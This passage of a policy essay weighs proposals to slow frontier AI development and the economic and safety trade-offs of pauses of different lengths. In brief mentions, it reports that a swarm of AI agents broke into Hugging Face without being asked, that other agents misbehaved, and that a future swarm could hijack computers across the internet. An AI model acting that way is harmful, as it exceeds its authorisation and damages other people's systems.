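The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes the longest delay. The project's forecasters, whose judgments Li Gan used in his models, imagine that the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and AI keeps improving at a slow, shared pace. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, in *AI 2040*, the July blog post that announced it.

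In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could hijack computers across the whole internet.

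Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Like Bostrom's preference for a late pause, this view depends on researchers learning quickly from nearly finished systems.

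On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), asking for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. One rule would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much better model to help build the next one. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely.

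Anthropic will try a 14-day version of that wait. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision.

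The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the company's other research would continue (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The project also estimated that a 14-day wait before every use of a new model in research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

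Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may lose Anthropic a good part of its lead while hardly changing when the first dangerous system appears. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay sets Anthropic back less and provides even less protection.

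OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how badly a model predicts text:

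perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that came next. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. Language models overtook people at predicting the next word years ago. The score can therefore rank models, but it is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds a person at science or persuasion.

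Altman added that the limits could rise as people grew more confident in safety measures and as human abilities grew, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on OpenAI's post, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems too harsh, since a rising limit can still hold a company back if somebody else decides when to raise it, but Downes is right if each company decides for itself.

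The word "pacing" obscures some of these differences. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack plans that its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that wouldn't appear. He thinks a halt is probably a blunder if a country later resumes in a worse position, but he distinguishes a halt from choosing the speed of development.

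### Would a pause ever end?

The idea soon met public opposition. TIME published Kumar's *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) on 28 September. Two months later, wolajacy, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, raised the fear that most resembles the older arguments about stagnation. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that a pause now would probably mean never developing it.

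In wolajacy's view, AI is driven by improving computer chips and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would leave and be hard to bring back, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period when funding for AI dries up. Only the slow improvement of chips would still drive AI forward.

That would be a severe slowdown. O'Neill and colleagues found that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every 5.3 months. If spending stopped growing and the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubled every two years, an increase that used to take one year would take about four and a half. But progress would continue. Funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and late 1980s, and it recovered both times when the technology had more to offer. Investors would have a much stronger reason to return now,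 because many of the models they would fund already earn money.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, finds the fear that a slowdown would become permanent baffling. She compares it to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case one can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and she suspects the worry comes from trusting today's society much more than later ones. She also thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little.

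Her reply is strongest against the idea that a pause would become permanent by accident, but some people want a very long pause on purpose. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a family of plans for a global pause that would "hopefully" last decades, during which people might develop better safety methods or "fortify" the pause so that it could continue indefinitely. Nuclear power also shows that a useful technology can stall for a generation, and a thirty-year pause, though not permanent, would last most of a working life.

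How much a small chance of a permanent pause matters depends on what people would lose by never getting superintelligence. On Jones's scale, with a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7. Never getting superintelligence would mean losing at most 1, while extinction would mean losing 7, so a 10% chance that a pause becomes permanent is no worse than an extra 1.4 percentage points of extinction risk. On Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today would live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so a permanent pause would be almost as bad for them as extinction. The same 10% chance would then be as bad as an extra 9.7 points of extinction risk. So wolajacy and Grace could agree on how likely a permanent pause is and still disagree about whether to risk it, if they expect superintelligence to extend lives by different amounts.

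### Slower AI and the rest of technology

Another objection is that stopping AI would mean stopping all technological progress. Thiel came close to saying this when he named "total stagnation" as the alternative to AI, and *The Enemies of Progress* predicted "deadly stagnation" if AI research slowed or stopped.

The current proposals would not slow most technology, including most uses of AI. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Hospitals, factories and laboratories could keep adopting existing models. Even a company that stopped training new models could speed up this adoption. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that such a company should move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume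 training if others don't follow its example.

The objection becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts. In Jones's model of automated research, a population shrinking by 1% a year could keep growing richer as long as machines took over at least 0.5% of the remaining research tasks each year. Laboratories could probably automate tasks at that rate for some years just by learning to use present models, though nobody knows when those models would run out of tasks they could do. If AI took over most invention, a limit on AI would eventually limit nearly all other technological progress. This is a reason to worry about a pause of several decades, but hardly about one of two years.

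Slower research might not delay AI by much. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months over the summer and autumn of 2026, and the company notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, it might be as fast as rushing. Rao makes the same argument in the subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The argument could well hold for a few months of extra care, but it can't justify a ten-year delay, because no company has lost anything like ten years to accidents.

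### How much growth is at stake

The people building AI expect it to bring very fast economic growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of their predictions. Amodei has suggested 10 to 15% a year, and Aschenbrenner 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

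The economists Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively, but they call annual economic growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this isn't a forecast. They advise asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, which would already be extraordinary for a rich country. At 16.6% a year, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

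Economic theory doesn't rule out such growth. Moll and Imas show that an ordinary textbook model produces explosive growth once machines can replace workers, because a shortage of labour no longer limits output. But this requires automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and AI to automate research as well. People must also keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of shifting their money towards human company, land or jobs too messy to automate. Someone must be able to afford the extra output, and cyberattacks mustn't destroy too much of it.

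A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, machines take over a share a of it at no cost, and everyone they displace moves to the work that remains. Output then rises by a factor of

1/(1 − a)

If other inventions keep adding 2% a year, machines would have to take over 35% of all work for growth to average 5% a year over 15 years, and 68% for it to average 10%. The calculation leaves out any new inventions by AI, which could raise growth further, but it also assumes displaced workers find new jobs immediately.

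*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's own research institute, gives a similar range. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed, and workers' share of national income would fall from 60% to 45%. The economy would then have to grow by a third to return workers' total income to its earlier level. Friedman would not count such a boom as growth until most people's living standards rose.

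Moll has bet that American output per person won't rise by 15% in any year through 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the rise must be measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a year. The same article reports that another economist, Gad Levanon, expects average growth of 3 to 4% through 2031 if there is no recession.

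Moll and Imas expect better AI to raise growth only after "long and variable lags". A hospital, for example, has to retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes before a better model changes how it treats patients. If they are right, a pause in frontier research would reduce growth only slightly at first, because organisations would still be catching up with the models they had. Most of the loss would come later, when organisations were ready for models that didn't yet exist.

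### What a two-year pause would cost

Suppose output would grow by 5% a year with new AI and by 2% without it. If growth is g₁ with new AI and g₀ during a pause of T years, output afterwards is lower by a fraction

1 − ((1 + g₀)/(1 + g₁))^T

A two-year pause leaves output 1 − (1.02/1.05)², or 5.6%, below the path it would have followed. Growth then returns to 5%, so the gap stays at 5.6% and people reach each level of income about 14 months late. If the pause never ended, the gap would be 44% after 20 years and would keep growing.

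The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates and for a ten-year pause, keeping growth without new AI at 2%.

| Growth with new AI | Output lost, two-year pause | Time behind | Output lost, ten-year pause | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.9% | 8 months | 9.3% | 3.3 years |
| 5% | 5.6% | 14 months | 25% | 5.9 years |
| 10% | 14% | 19 months | 53% | 7.9 years |
| 15% | 21% | 21 months | 70% | 8.6 years |
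| 30% | 38% | 22 months | 91% | 9.2 years |

The ten-year columns exaggerate the cost of *AI 2040* because AI keeps improving during the delay it describes. They are also based on the assumption that new AI would raise growth immediately. If growth would otherwise be 5%, Anthropic's measure, which would hold AI back by three days, would lower later output by about 0.02%, or $20 a year for each American.

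Letting existing AI spread also reduces the loss. If its adoption alone kept growth at 3.5% during a two-year pause, output would end up 2.8% lower instead of 5.6% lower.

Jones's scale gives a rough idea of how much a pause would have to reduce extinction risk to make up for the lost income. With logarithmic utility, a permanent 5.6% cut in income lowers yearly welfare by about 0.06 from a level of 6, which is as bad as an extra one-percentage-point risk of extinction. A two-year pause that lowered the risk by more than one percentage point would be worth the lost income, even for people who care only about those now alive.

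Faster growth would mean that a pause gave up more output, but the forecasts of very fast growth assume an AI that can replace most human workers, and that kind of AI is also the most likely to escape human control. Someone who believes Amodei's growth figures therefore has reason to take his fears seriously too. Moll and Imas's view supports a pause more strongly in some ways, because if AI's abilities grow explosively while the economy responds slowly, the dangers could arrive years before most of the growth.

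### What the example leaves out

GDP doesn't include the value of a longer life. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 136 million people, or 1.7% of the world's population, would probably die during a two-year pause. If AI could have saved all of them, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by another 1.7 percentage points. If AI could have saved only one in ten, the figure would be 0.17 points.

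The most pessimistic figure and the loss of income add up to about 2.7 points. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at 15 to 25%. If the chance is 20%, two years of safety research would have to remove about a seventh of the danger to offset the 2.7 points. That seems achievable if researchers can learn as much from present models as Amodei believes, though nobody has shown that they can.

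The example also assumes that the rest of the economy carries on as usual, although AI spending now contributes noticeably to American growth. According to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), the consultancy expects that a retreat in AI investment could slow the economy but probably wouldn't cause a recession if demand for AI services stayed firm. Countries that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, would suffer more. In a much worse case, where the pause reduced growth to zero for two years, output would end up 9.3% lower instead of 5.6%, unless the economy later recovered the lost growth.

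The most serious omission is that rivals might not pause. If American companies stopped for two years and Chinese ones continued, the world might lose less growth, because people could use Chinese models, but it would also gain much less safety. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

Parrack thinks the United States nevertheless has room to slow down, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese competitor, and he estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. That figure is close to the square root of 3.5, so he is assuming strongly diminishing returns, equivalent to a λ of about ½ in Jones's equation for ideas. If the two companies were equally able, the American one could match its competitor's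 research speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety or for serving customers.

Lifland doubts that a national lead is enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and the United States isn't that far ahead. He wants an immediate pause on AI research, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiations. If those failed, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has room for reasonable precautions, but complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that careful companies can make the risks very small.

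The choice is harder for a single company. The commenter who gave Amodei's estimates supposes that things go well 80% of the time if a careful company leads the race and only 60% if another company does. The careful company would then make disaster more likely by stopping alone. Alexander similarly argues that companies worried about safety should keep their lead until the last moment, then use it up studying AI that is almost superintelligent. Irving answers that a company can announce a pause and end it if nobody follows, so it needn't give up the whole race. Irving admits that such a promise is awkward to keep, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really slowing down.

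These plans for using a lead all assume that the lead is real. Parrack warns that it could vanish overnight if China stole the leading models or copied the methods behind them, and that American companies aren't on course to keep out a determined government. Anthropic's six weeks may therefore matter more for securing its models than for postponing the danger by 2 or 3 days.
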